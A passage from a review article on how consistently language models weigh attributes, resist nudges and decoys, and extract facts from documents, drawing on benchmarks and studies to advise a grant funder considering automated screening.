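Four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, are missing from the table because their choices produced no sensible weights. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room, and some of the fitted weights implied that a model preferred to pay more. This is fairly good evidence that very small models can't make this kind of trade-off. The table can't show an effect of size, because the three large models come from different developers and generations.

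The traveller had expressed no preferences, so none of these values is wrong, but some are unstable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms in every pair, the value of the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama, rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o, and barely changed for Gemini.

The models valued club access highly partly because its description was longer and mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails. Removing those details roughly halved its value in all three models. Adding two sentences about sunsets and famous people's boats nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for the view, and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Reusens and colleagues say this sensitivity to descriptions leaves the models open to manipulation. Breakfast is worth money, though, so a careful human would also pay more for a club known to provide it.

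*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) is a cleaner test because it kept the product specifications identical and added only marketing copy to an invented brand competing with a real one. When the copy made claims of authority, such as clinical trials, GPT chose the invented brand 15.0% of the time for subtle claims, 68.8% for moderate ones and 92.5% for aggressive ones. Claude chose it 13.8%, 55.0% and 8.8% of the time, respectively. Grant applicants also decide how strongly to describe their merits, and the same boast could help with one model and hurt with another.

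The weights also depend on what the prompt says about the user. When Reusens and colleagues described the traveller as a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time, so there was no trade-off to measure. When they described a business traveller whose company was paying, its apparent willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562. That figure is so high mostly because the calculation divides by the weight of price, which was close to zero.

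### Ratings, prices and sales talk

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment to a realistic online shop. Seventeen models each opened the pages of two similar products and put one in the basket. In some trials, one product carried a nudge, a line such as "This product is a best seller!" The table gives the percentage-point change in a product's chance of being chosen. The last column comes from pairs with equal ratings and prices.

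| Model | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +17 | +62 | +25 | +13 | +53 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | +37 | +28 | +4 | +12 |
| GPT-4.1 | +8 | +43 | +32 | +30 | +57 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | +47 | +33 | +37 | +56 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35 | +8 | +9 | +1 | −6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5 | +65 | +30 | +1 | +10 |
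| People | +4 | +5 | +9 | +10 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever product was shown first, so almost nothing else affected its choice. When ratings were equal, most models favoured the product shown second, whereas early options gained in the long lists tested by Lin and colleagues. Larger models were not more resistant to nudges. With all else equal, a nudge shifted GPT-5's choices by 53 points and GPT-5 Nano's by 12.

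Cherep and colleagues call the models strongly biased because they reacted far more than the 30 human participants. That description seems too harsh for ratings and prices, which are good reasons to choose a product when the shopper has expressed no other preference. Some of the nudges, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", were also real savings. Position is the only column in the table that could never be a good reason to choose a product.

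The way the models combined attributes is more worrying for a funder. When ratings were equal, the effect of a lower price rose from 25 to 76 points in GPT-5 and from 30 to 93 in Llama 4 Maverick. The models seem to have compared ratings first and used price mainly to break ties, although the products in those pairs were also different, which may explain part of the rise. They also responded much more to which product was cheaper than to how much cheaper it was. A weighted sum depends on the size of each difference, so a model that decides this way would apply the funder's formula wrongly even if it read every score correctly. One sentence about the user's priorities, such as a tight budget, also made the relevant attribute override most of the others. A prompt that mentions value for money could therefore produce decisions based largely on cost.

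Newer models are still easy to sway. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. On average, the models picked the premium version more than twice as often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure (as a treat, for example) as when it suggested a practical need. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, so the effect looks more like a general lean towards the premium product than a consistent change in the weights of price and quality.

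The shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since a shopper who wants a treat may well want the better version. Neither using a larger model nor adding reasoning reliably reduced it. The shift was about three times as large in Gemma 3 27B as in Gemma 3 4B, and reasoning increased it in two of the four Qwen models tested. It was largest where the model's choices had been nearly evenly split between the options without the cue.

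### Irrelevant attributes and numbers

Models seem good at ignoring plainly irrelevant attributes. Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. Models named these attributes as decisive in at most 0.3% of cases, and they were decisive according to the weights in at most 1.6%.

Irrelevant numbers can also pull a model's estimate towards them. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) asked models for facts such as the area of a city, after giving them example questions and answers about other cities. The models' answers drifted towards the average of the numbers in the examples, even after the researchers allowed for the true value. The drift grew with the number of examples and was stronger in Llama 3.1 8B and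 Qwen2.5-3B than in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-32B. The examples also disturbed how the larger models represented the quantity internally, but this affected their answers less.

The experiment tested old models on recalling facts, which is a different task from judging a record. It is most relevant where a model has to estimate something the record doesn't contain, such as a reasonable budget for a project, while other applicants' budgets are in view. It is less relevant where the model only has to copy a sum from the application.

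### Picking the same attributes twice

Before weighing attributes, a model may have to decide which ones matter. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) tested this on surveys with 207 to 582 variables. They asked six Llama and Qwen models to choose the five variables that would best predict a person's answer to another question. They repeated each choice 30 or 100 times, shuffling the list between runs.

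Larger models chose more consistently in both families, but even the most consistent, Llama 3.3 70B, included its most frequently chosen variable in only 58% of runs on average. The models were less consistent when they scored each variable separately from 0 to 100. Agreement between the resulting rankings averaged 0.25 to 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement generally improved with size among the Llama models, but the largest Qwen model had the lowest agreement in its family.

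Sets of five variables picked by simple correlation predicted survey answers more accurately than sets of five picked by the models. The comparison favours correlation, which used people's actual answers, while the models saw only the wording of the questions. But it shows that a larger model's steadier selection can still be a poor one. A funder with records of past decisions could check which attributes predicted successful projects before relying on a model's list.

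### Decoys

A logit model with fixed weights predicts that adding an option won't change the odds between the existing ones. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and people often violate it. In the decoy effect, for example, a shop that sells two products adds a third that is clearly worse than the first but not the second, and the first then tends to sell more.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found it in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one of their six jobs, a hospital is hiring a nurse, and the prompt describes two kinds of experience as equally important:

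| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

Adding C, the decoy, made the models more likely to choose A, although C is worse than A on both attributes and should make no difference to the choice between A and B. The researchers averaged over every order of the candidates, so position doesn't explain the result. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5 and varied more between jobs. For mechanical engineers, GPT-4 showed no significant effect until the researchers changed the decoy's qualifications. A detailed warning about decoys did not reliably remove the bias. In GPT-3.5, the decoy helped A only if the prompt used the same pronoun, "his" or "her", for A and C, even though the pronoun is irrelevant to the choice. Decoys can arise by accident, for example when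 an applicant's old CV stays on file beside the updated one.

More recently, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a decision model, on sorting bank customers' messages and other short texts by subject. They took cases where the model gave some probability to both the right label and a wrong one, then added a third label. Every kind of added label shifted the odds between the original two, typically by 0.20 to 0.52 in log-odds on the two main datasets. This would move a probability of 50% to between 55% and 63%. Adding a label similar to the wrong one took probability away from the wrong one, which is the opposite of a decoy effect.

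One subject label can't be worse than another on any attribute, so the study can't show whether decoys still affect current models' choices in hiring. It suggests that a funder should not compare Jev's probabilities across lists with different options. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option almost eliminated the shifts, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list.

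### From seven attributes to twenty

The experiments that recover weights used two to seven attributes, usually set out in a few lines. In a ten-page application with twenty attributes, a low weight would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the model considers the attribute unimportant or that it often misses or misreads it. Having the model copy out the values as well would help to distinguish the two, although a model that copies a value correctly may still not use it. None of these studies measured how the weights change as the same record gets longer, so they can't show whether length or load makes a model neglect some attributes.

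Even a stable weight can be wrong. Suppose the funder's rules count importance twice as much as feasibility, but the model counts them equally. An application that scores 5 for importance and 2 for feasibility should win by 12 points to 11 against one that scores 3 for importance and 5 for feasibility. The model will instead prefer the second application, by 8 to 7, every time. Repeating the decision would not expose this error, but comparing the recovered weights with the funder's would.

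## Benchmarks that compare model sizes and generations

Most of the experiments so far changed the record, the rules or the options. A benchmark keeps these fixed and changes the model, so a funder can use it to judge whether a larger or newer model is worth paying for. The benchmark closest to the funder's task is AA-Paperclip, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, released in November 2026.

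### Fifteen answers about one document

AA-Paperclip has 1,500 documents: résumés, receipts, invoices and research papers about AI. They are private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. For each document, a model makes five decisions and extracts ten facts, and it passes only if all 15 answers are right.

| Model | Kind | Documents passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 92% |
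| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 86% |
| Drex Max v1.1 | Decision model | 63% |
| GLiDE v1.2 | Decision model | 62% |
| Decider v1.2 | Decision model | 55% |
| Clef | Decision model | 36% |
| Celeris-1.1 Decision | Decision model | 24% |

Drex Max got 97% of single answers right and passed 63% of documents, the rate expected if its errors were independent (0.97¹⁵ ≈ 63%). The exact match is partly luck, because an accuracy that rounds to 97% could give anything from 59% to 68%. But strongly clustered errors would have produced a much higher pass rate, up to 97%. At 97% accuracy, a document has 0.45 wrong answers on average. Since 37% of documents failed, each failed document had about 1.2 wrong answers on average, which means most had only one.

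Haiku got 99% of single answers right and had a pass rate of 92%. These figures don't show that its errors cluster, because independent errors could also produce them. At exactly 99% accuracy, independent errors would give a pass rate of 86% (0.99¹⁵), but an accuracy that rounds to 99% can lie anywhere between 98.5% and 99.5%, which would give a pass rate between 80% and 93%.

Drex Max made all five decisions correctly on 71% of documents and extracted all ten facts correctly on 88%. If errors are independent, that corresponds to about 93% accuracy per decision and 99% per fact, so a decision was about five times as likely to be wrong as a fact. The average of 97% overstates how accurately the model makes decisions, because ten of the 15 answers are facts.

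The two figures also suggest that misread facts did not cause most of the wrong decisions. If they had, wrong facts and wrong decisions would tend to occur in the same documents, and the overall pass rate could have been as high as 71%. It was 63%, close to the product of 71% and 88%, which is the rate expected if the two kinds of failure were independent. Du and colleagues similarly found that a model can copy the evidence correctly and still answer wrongly. However, the decisions may depend on parts of the document that none of the ten facts cover.

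AA-Paperclip provides little evidence about long inputs. Drex Max, which is billed once for each document, used about 9,000 tokens per task, roughly the length of two ten-page applications. The test is also stricter than a weighted sum with a large margin, where the decision can stay the same even if a score is misread.

The test has little room left to separate the best language models. If 0.5% of the reference answers were wrong, a perfect model would fail about 7% of documents, because each of those would contain at least one wrong reference answer. Some of the 8% of documents that Haiku failed could therefore be due to errors in the reference answers.

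### Rewarding a model for knowing when it may be wrong

The pass rate ignores confidence, which matters to a funder that sends doubtful cases to a human. For that reason, Artificial Analysis ranks models by a Decision Score. Each question scores

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

where p is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Some examples:

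| Answer | p | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.9 | 1 | 99.5 |
| Unsure and right | 0.4 | 1 | 82 |
| Unsure and wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 42 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.9 | 0 | 9.5 |

Averaged over a test, this equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

The formula comes from a simple model of how people use such answers, which Artificial Analysis describes as a payoff averaged over every threshold. Suppose the funder acts on an answer only if p is above a threshold t, and otherwise passes the case to a human. One set of payoffs that produces the formula is:

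1. A right answer that the funder acts on earns 100 × (1 − t) points.
2. A wrong answer that it acts on costs 100 × t points.
3. A case that it passes on earns nothing.

With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains, so a cautious funder would set the threshold that high. The Decision Score is the average of the points over all thresholds from 0 to 1, plus 50.

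For AA-Paperclip, the whole document counts as one question, and p is the product of the model's 15 probabilities. A model that passes 63% of documents scores 63 if it gives every document a probability of 100%, about 70 if it gives every document 63%, and 81.5 if it gives 100% to the documents it gets right and 0% to the rest. The score therefore rewards calibration, and it gives a larger reward for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

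Clef and Celeris both had Decision Scores of about 54.5. Clef passed 36% of documents and Celeris 24%, but Celeris had a lower (better) Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.27. Scoring them equally is reasonable if the funder might use any threshold. A funder that has already chosen a threshold should calculate the payoff there, because the average includes many thresholds it would never use.

The Decision Index is a weighted average of six tests. AA-Paperclip makes up 30% of it, and judgements about workplace documents make up another 15%. The remaining 55% covers factual knowledge, difficult exam questions, when to use software tools, and whether answers stay the same when questions are reworded. On the second version of the index, Haiku scored 77, GPT-6 Luna 76 and Drex Max 73. The gap was wider on AA-Paperclip, where Haiku passed almost 50% more documents than Drex Max. The AA-Paperclip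 result is more useful to a funder than the index score.

### What the extra accuracy costs

Artificial Analysis also measured cost and time, averaged over the tasks in the index:

| Model | Cost per million tasks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $6,240 | 32.65 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna | $1,530 | 11.34 seconds |
| Drex Max v1.1 | $102 | 0.275 seconds |

Haiku costs about 60 times as much as Drex Max and takes about 120 times as long. For 1,000 applications, a funder would pay about $6 for Haiku and 10 cents for Drex Max. Haiku would need nine hours to process them one after another, though a funder could run many at once. If the pass rates on AA-Paperclip carried over, Haiku would return 290 more error-free records than Drex Max. Long applications would cost more than these averages, but the difference in cost between the models would be small compared with the cost of a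 human reviewer's time. Decision models make more sense for a company that decides millions of cases a day or needs an answer while a customer waits.

A model's price per token can be a poor guide to its cost per task. GLiDE's list price is only a third higher than Drex Max's, but GLiDE bills the document again for every question, so an AA-Paperclip task uses about 63,000 input tokens instead of 9,000. GLiDE costs $780 per million tasks, nearly eight times as much as Drex Max.

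### One family at three sizes

To see what size contributes, it helps to compare models that one developer released at the same time. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, tested 11 models on inputs of up to about 128,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family is the most useful comparison because its three versions all date from 14 April 2025. Their scores out of 100 were:

| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
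|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from one passage among many | 88 | 82 | 56 |
| Combine facts from several passages | 70 | 64 | 41 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a novel | 97 | 82 | 72 |
| Return one particular earlier reply | 21 | 21 | 17 |

The larger versions also did better on a fifth task, summarising a novel. On the two tasks that involve finding passages, scores fell much more from mini to nano than from GPT-4.1 to mini. Each task has only 100 questions, so the six-point differences between GPT-4.1 and mini could be chance, but the 25-to-32-point differences between GPT-4.1 and nano on the first three tasks are too large to be chance.

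In the last task, a long chat contains several identical requests, such as "write a riddle about cars", and the model has to repeat its sixth riddle word for word. No model scored above 26, even though the score measures similarity to the correct text, so a wrong riddle can score above zero. The task requires the model to count the riddles, although Mai and Attia call it computationally simple. Barbero and colleagues showed why counting is hard for transformers.

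The differences between Amazon's Nova Lite and the larger Nova Pro are too small to show that the smaller model is better, so they don't clearly contradict the pattern. Lite averaged 40.4 and Pro 39.2. They tied on one task, Pro won another by two points, and Lite won the questions about novels by three points out of 100.

HELM Long Context shows that larger models usually score higher on long inputs, but it doesn't show whether their scores drop less as inputs get longer. Measuring that would require asking the same questions with short inputs and comparing the drops. The models' ranking closely matched their ranking on HELM's general tests (a rank correlation of 0.90), so a large part of the larger models' advantage may be general ability.

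### What the newest models can and can't keep track of

The models in HELM Long Context are now several generations old. StateBench, which the research institute Ai2 introduced in November 2026, tests current models on tracking values that change through a long text. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026) gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary the knife just before a murder, so the reader has to update who holds it.

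The benchmark's paper, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), defines four levels of difficulty. In terms of a grant application, they are:

1. A value is set once and doesn't change.
2. A new value can replace an old one, as when a revised budget replaces the original.
3. A value can change by an amount that depends on what it was before, as when an amendment adds £5,000 to the travel budget.
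4. Two values can swap, as when the lead applicant and a partner exchange roles.

StateBench first generates a problem at level 4, with a set of variables and between 8 and 64,000 updates. It then makes the easier versions by changing only the type of update. The number of variables and the positions of the updates stay the same, and the length stays about the same. The load is higher at levels 3 and 4, where many updates can affect the final answer, than at levels 1 and 2, where few can.

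The test covered four models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well at levels 1 and 2, but at levels 3 and 4 their performance fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This is strong evidence that load can make current models fail at lengths they otherwise handle well. Length still matters at the harder levels, but longer texts at those levels also contain more updates to follow.

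Level 2 resembles the experiment by Wang and Sun, in which Llama 4 Maverick became worse at finding the latest values as labels were added. The newest models succeed at level 2, which suggests that models have improved at this task, although the tests differ in too many ways to measure the gain. A typical grant application has a handful of amendments, not thousands, so failures at the harder levels are a greater risk for long account histories. A few lines of ordinary code can solve every level exactly.

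Size helped the open models mainly at the easier levels. A transformer with 275 million parameters fell to chance even at level 1 when the text was longer than the texts in its main training, while two models with 7 billion parameters did well there and got about 90% right at level 2. At level 4, every open model scored at chance at every length. The researchers tried each problem in six layouts and reported the best result for the open models, so these scores are optimistic.

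*CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) tested five models on documents from four invented companies with 12 to 10,000 employees. The largest collections contain more than 230,000 documents, and the models did worse as the collections approached realistic sizes. A larger company has more text, but also more people and events to confuse with each other, so this result doesn't show how much of the decline comes from the length of the record and how much from the number of people and events in it.

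### Tests on professional documents

GDP.pdf is closer to reading a real application. Artificial Analysis (2026) added it to its general Intelligence Index in September 2026. It has 100 tasks from ten professional fields, based on 4,592 pages of documents, or about 46 pages per task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model tries every task five times, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria. The tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 each.

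A low pass rate on such a test is compatible with good answers. A model that met 95% of the criteria, with independent errors, would pass only about half of its attempts. The grading adds errors of its own, because another language model judges each criterion. If that judge wrongly failed 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect model would still fail about 12% of its attempts. (A lenient judge would have the opposite effect, as it did in the experiment by Harada and colleagues.)

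The number of criteria also affects comparisons between benchmarks. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, the typical task has 55 criteria. A model with an independent 99% chance of meeting each criterion would pass 58% of such tasks if it had to meet all 55, and nearly 90% if it could miss one. A 60% pass rate therefore reflects far more accurate work on 55 criteria than on AA-Paperclip's 15 answers. Artificial Analysis also runs a separate medical test of reasoning over long inputs, MLCR-AA.

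Benchmarks now become outdated within months, which makes it hard to follow accuracy over several generations on one test. This is how much room the tests discussed here have left:

| Test | Latest evidence | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Dropped in September 2026 as saturated | None |
| HELM, questions about a novel | Best score 97% in 2025 | Very little |
| HELM, returning an earlier reply | Best score 26 out of 100 in 2025 | A lot in 2025 |
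| StateBench, levels 1 and 2 | Strong results in 2026 | Little |
| StateBench, levels 3 and 4 | Chance on long inputs in 2026 | A lot |
| AA-Paperclip, language models | 92% in November 2026 | Little |
| AA-Paperclip, decision models | 69% in December 2026 | A lot |

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) also removed AA-LCR, its own test of reasoning over long inputs, from the Intelligence Index. The removal by itself doesn't show that models had mastered the test.

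### Successive releases at one price

The 69% in the table is for Snap 1.3, a decision model from Subquadratic whose successive versions offer the best available comparison of generations. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) gives index scores of 68 for Snap 1.1, 73 for Snap 1.2 and 77 for Snap 1.3. Snap 1.2 and Snap 1.3 both cost $0.04 per million input tokens and $137 per million tasks. The equal prices suggest that the two models are similar in size, though a developer can also enlarge a model without raising its price.

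Snap 1.3 passed 69% of AA-Paperclip documents, up from 62% for Snap 1.2. If errors were independent, a rise in per-answer accuracy of 0.7 points, from 96.9% to 97.6%, would be enough to produce this gain. Reporting only average accuracy would therefore understate the benefit to a funder, who would receive seven more error-free records in every hundred. The average Brier score over the index fell from 0.17 to 0.14, and answers changed less when the questions were reworded.

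Snap 1.3 scored 77, the same score Haiku got on the previous version of the index, even though Haiku passed 92% of documents. A newer decision model can evidently catch up on the overall score while still passing far fewer complete records.

### Reasoning effort as a hidden difference

Reasoning effort can distort comparisons of both size and generation. In AA-Paperclip, Haiku and GPT-6 Luna ran at maximum effort, while decision models write nothing before answering. The 29-point gap between Haiku and Drex Max therefore reflects both the change of model and the effect of reasoning. Running Haiku with as little reasoning as possible would help separate the two.

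Comparisons of the newest flagship models have the same problem. On the October version of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol 55, all at the "max" setting, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 at the "high" setting. According to Artificial Analysis, GDP.pdf accounts for only 5% of the index, and coding and science account for half. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model would best judge an application, and the difference in settings makes Gemini's score harder to compare with the others.

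Gains from more reasoning effort can also be mistaken for gains from a newer model generation. In the padding experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort was almost as stable as GPT-5.5 with no reasoning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger inference budgets than usual on five benchmarks and used at most 100 tasks from each. For both reasons, according to the paper, its scores can't be compared directly with published ones.

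OpenAI's models would allow a cleaner experiment. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 both come in Luna and Sol tiers, so running all four models on the same records would separate the effect of tier from the effect of generation. The experiment would need to run each model at several effort levels and count the tokens it wrote, because "high" may mean more reasoning in one generation than in another.

### Does reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

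Researchers disagree about whether models that are more accurate on average are also more reliable. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. They argued in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models, and models trained more heavily to follow instructions, had become less reliable. These models gave more right answers, but they were also less likely to decline a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. Even the best models failed some easy questions.

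Suppose an older model decides 30 of 100 funding applications correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to decide the other 50. A newer model gets 60 right and 35 wrong, and declines to decide five. The newer model is right twice as often, but if the funder checks only the declined cases, 35 mistakes go undetected instead of 20. Which difference matters more depends on whether the funder can check the model's answers.

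Rabanser and colleagues make a similar argument about newer models. They studied agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, and concluded that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. One of their measures, consistency, would lag behind accuracy because of how it is calculated. Its formula is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 when a model improves from 10% to 50% on a task, then returns to 0.64 when the model reaches 90%. Models that are learning to do new tasks can therefore look less consistent. The warning is still useful, because a model that succeeds half the time is unreliable.

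Joint accuracy, the share of records with every answer correct, rises slowly at first and then quickly as per-answer accuracy improves. With 15 independent answers, raising per-answer accuracy from 60% to 80% increases joint accuracy from almost nothing to 4%, while raising it from 97% to 99% increases joint accuracy from 63% to 86%. The best language models have reached the steep part of this curve on short documents, and most decision models are still moving up it.

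AA-AnalystAgent, a test with 80 questions about spreadsheets and other documents, counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right in all five attempts. Of two models that are each right in 80% of attempts, one that always solves the same 80% of questions would score 80%, while one with an 80% chance on every question would score about 33%. Artificial Analysis also reports the average over attempts, so readers can see whether the two scores rise together.

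Some evidence suggests that the newest models are becoming more consistent. Seven of them each solved the same 30 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis left those problems out of its index. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, padding also hurt GPT-5.5's performance on its worst-hit questions far less than it hurt GPT-5.4's. Neither result concerns decisions about records, but both are evidence against the view that reliability barely improves between generations.

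It is less clear that models are getting better at recognising their own mistakes, which was the main complaint in 2024. On a set of very hard exam questions, Snap 1.3 was more cautious than Snap 1.2 but worse at choosing which questions to answer. According to Artificial Analysis, it attempted 22% of the questions, down from 50%. Its wrong answers fell from 41% of all questions to 20%, which is good for a funder that wants fewer undetected errors. But its correct answers also fell, from 9% of all questions to 2%, so only about 9% of its attempts were right, compared with 18% for Snap 1.2.

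## Studies of real documents scored against human reviewers

A funder can also test a model on its own files, for example fifty past applications. The model and two staff members separately fill in the same form for each application. A third person settles any disagreements between the staff members, and the funder scores the model against the settled answers. Hospitals and research groups have run several studies of this kind. Their documents are more varied than those in AA-Paperclip, and the best studies also show how often people make mistakes on the same task.

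### 185 fields from an ultrasound report

In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 49 ultrasound reports from a Canadian clinic. The scans were for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The models and a research assistant each filled in 185 fields per report, and the researchers scored their answers against a set that expert sonographers had double-checked.

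| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between reports | Wrong fields per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.0% | 6.9 points | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.5% | 4.6 points | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.9% | 4.7 points | 39 |
| Research assistant | 98.4% | 2.1 points | 3 |

The best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 80.0% of free-text fields and 77.3% of categories, which had to be chosen from a fixed list. It left out findings, misread negations and picked the wrong term from the list, but it rarely misunderstood a report. A common error was to read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but not split them across the three fields provided.

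Li and colleagues suggest checking dates and numbers automatically and having people review the categories and free text, because a program can detect a missing dimension but can't tell a wrong category from a right one. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most barely helped.

Categories make up 157 of the fields, so the accuracies by type of field imply an overall accuracy of about 78%, not 86%. A field also counts as right if the model and the reference both leave it blank, so part of the score comes from recognising what a report doesn't mention.

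Accuracy varied enough between reports to show that errors cluster in real documents. If errors were independent, 86% accuracy would give a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, but it was 6.9. In a few reports, the model got more than 60 fields wrong because the layout was unusual or the text was full of negated and conditional findings. Someone who has just checked ten good extractions may not expect a report with so many errors.

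### Easy dates and hard dates

Dates were the easiest fields in the ultrasound reports but among the hardest in the hospital records that Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. Two people trained to extract data from medical records answered a heart registry's questions about 25 patients and agreed about 98% of the time. Two Claude models, which split the questions between them, matched the final answers exactly 87% of the time.

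Accuracy fell from 96.1% on simple questions, such as whether a patient had received a drug, to 62.0% on the timing of events. It was 20% for the date and time of arrival. An ultrasound report probably gives its date only once, whereas a hospital record may give different arrival times in the ambulance crew's notes, the triage note and the bill. Matheson and colleagues think the main difficulty is reconciling such sources. That fits the experiments in which competing statements did more harm than neutral text.

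The 62.0% is imprecise because it is based on only four timing questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the complex questions and the older, smaller Haiku 3.5 answered the simple ones, so the gap might have been wider if one model had answered everything. All four authors work for or advise Carta Healthcare, which conducted the study.

The prompt told the models to decline if they were unsure, but they declined to answer only 1% of all questions and 4.9% of those about timing. A funder that relied on the models to flag doubtful cases would have missed most of these errors. It would do better to find out which attributes the models often get wrong. Of the 157 questions with at least 20 answers, 61 had perfect accuracy and six had 60% or less.

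### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 on 536 papers

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) compared two model generations on 536 papers about simulations of COVID-19. Human reviewers had spent about a year recording 21 attributes of each paper, such as the country it studied and whether its code was available. Each model did the same job for less than $10.

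| Type of field | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 81.6% | 85.0% |
| One choice from a list | 81.2% | 84.0% |
| All choices that apply | 58.3% | 66.0% |

These scores include partial credit. If the reviewers ticked three methods and the model ticked only two of them, it scored two thirds.

More than half of the gain in the last row comes from one field, which covers how the papers' authors evaluated their simulations. The score on that field rose from 53.9% to 71.4%. GPT-5.0 scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1 on five of the 21 fields. GPT-5.0 reasons before answering by default and GPT-4.1 does not, so some of the gain may come from reasoning.

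The two human reviewers agreed on only 74% of answers, and a third person settled the rest. If that person always sided with one of the two, the reviewers matched the final answers about 87% of the time on average (74% plus half of the remaining 26%). GPT-5.0 scored 81.7% overall, somewhat worse than a single reviewer. The comparison is rough, because the model received partial credit and the reviewers helped produce the final answers.

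### When the reference is wrong

Reviewers' mistakes limit the accuracy that a study can measure. Take a yes/no question that the model answers correctly with probability a, and for which the reference answer is wrong with probability e. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term covers cases where the model and the reference are both wrong and therefore agree. If 5% of reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%. The limit is lower for whole records, as in the AA-Paperclip example.

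The error rate in real reference data can be higher than 5%. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model matched 83.8% of the values in a hospital's routine data on radiotherapy patients, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine values were wrong. The model's true accuracy was therefore between 76.3%, if it repeated every mistake in the data, and 91.3%, if it was right in all of those cases.

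Models and people share some errors because some documents are hard for everyone. A model in *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* failed on eight cases, and at least one of two human observers also made a mistake on four of them. Shared errors can make a model's measured accuracy higher than its true accuracy.

Errors in the reference answers can also hide a model's advantage over human reviewers. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes an earlier study in which a model identified symptomatic heart failure with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for trained staff. If the researchers had scored the model against the staff's answers, its measured accuracy would have been only about 90% to 94%.

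Cinar and colleagues propose finding suspect reference answers by looking for fields on which two models agree with each other more than with the reviewers. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.0 gave the same answer 87.1% of the time on whether a paper extended an existing simulation, but matched the reviewers only 77.6% and 80.0% of the time. Such agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, since two models from one developer may make the same mistakes.

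Researchers can avoid human labels by constructing records with a known answer. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman and Shen (2026) built sets of résumés in which one candidate was better qualified for the job. Many models did not consistently choose that candidate, and disagreement between reviewers can't explain these errors.

### When one criterion decides

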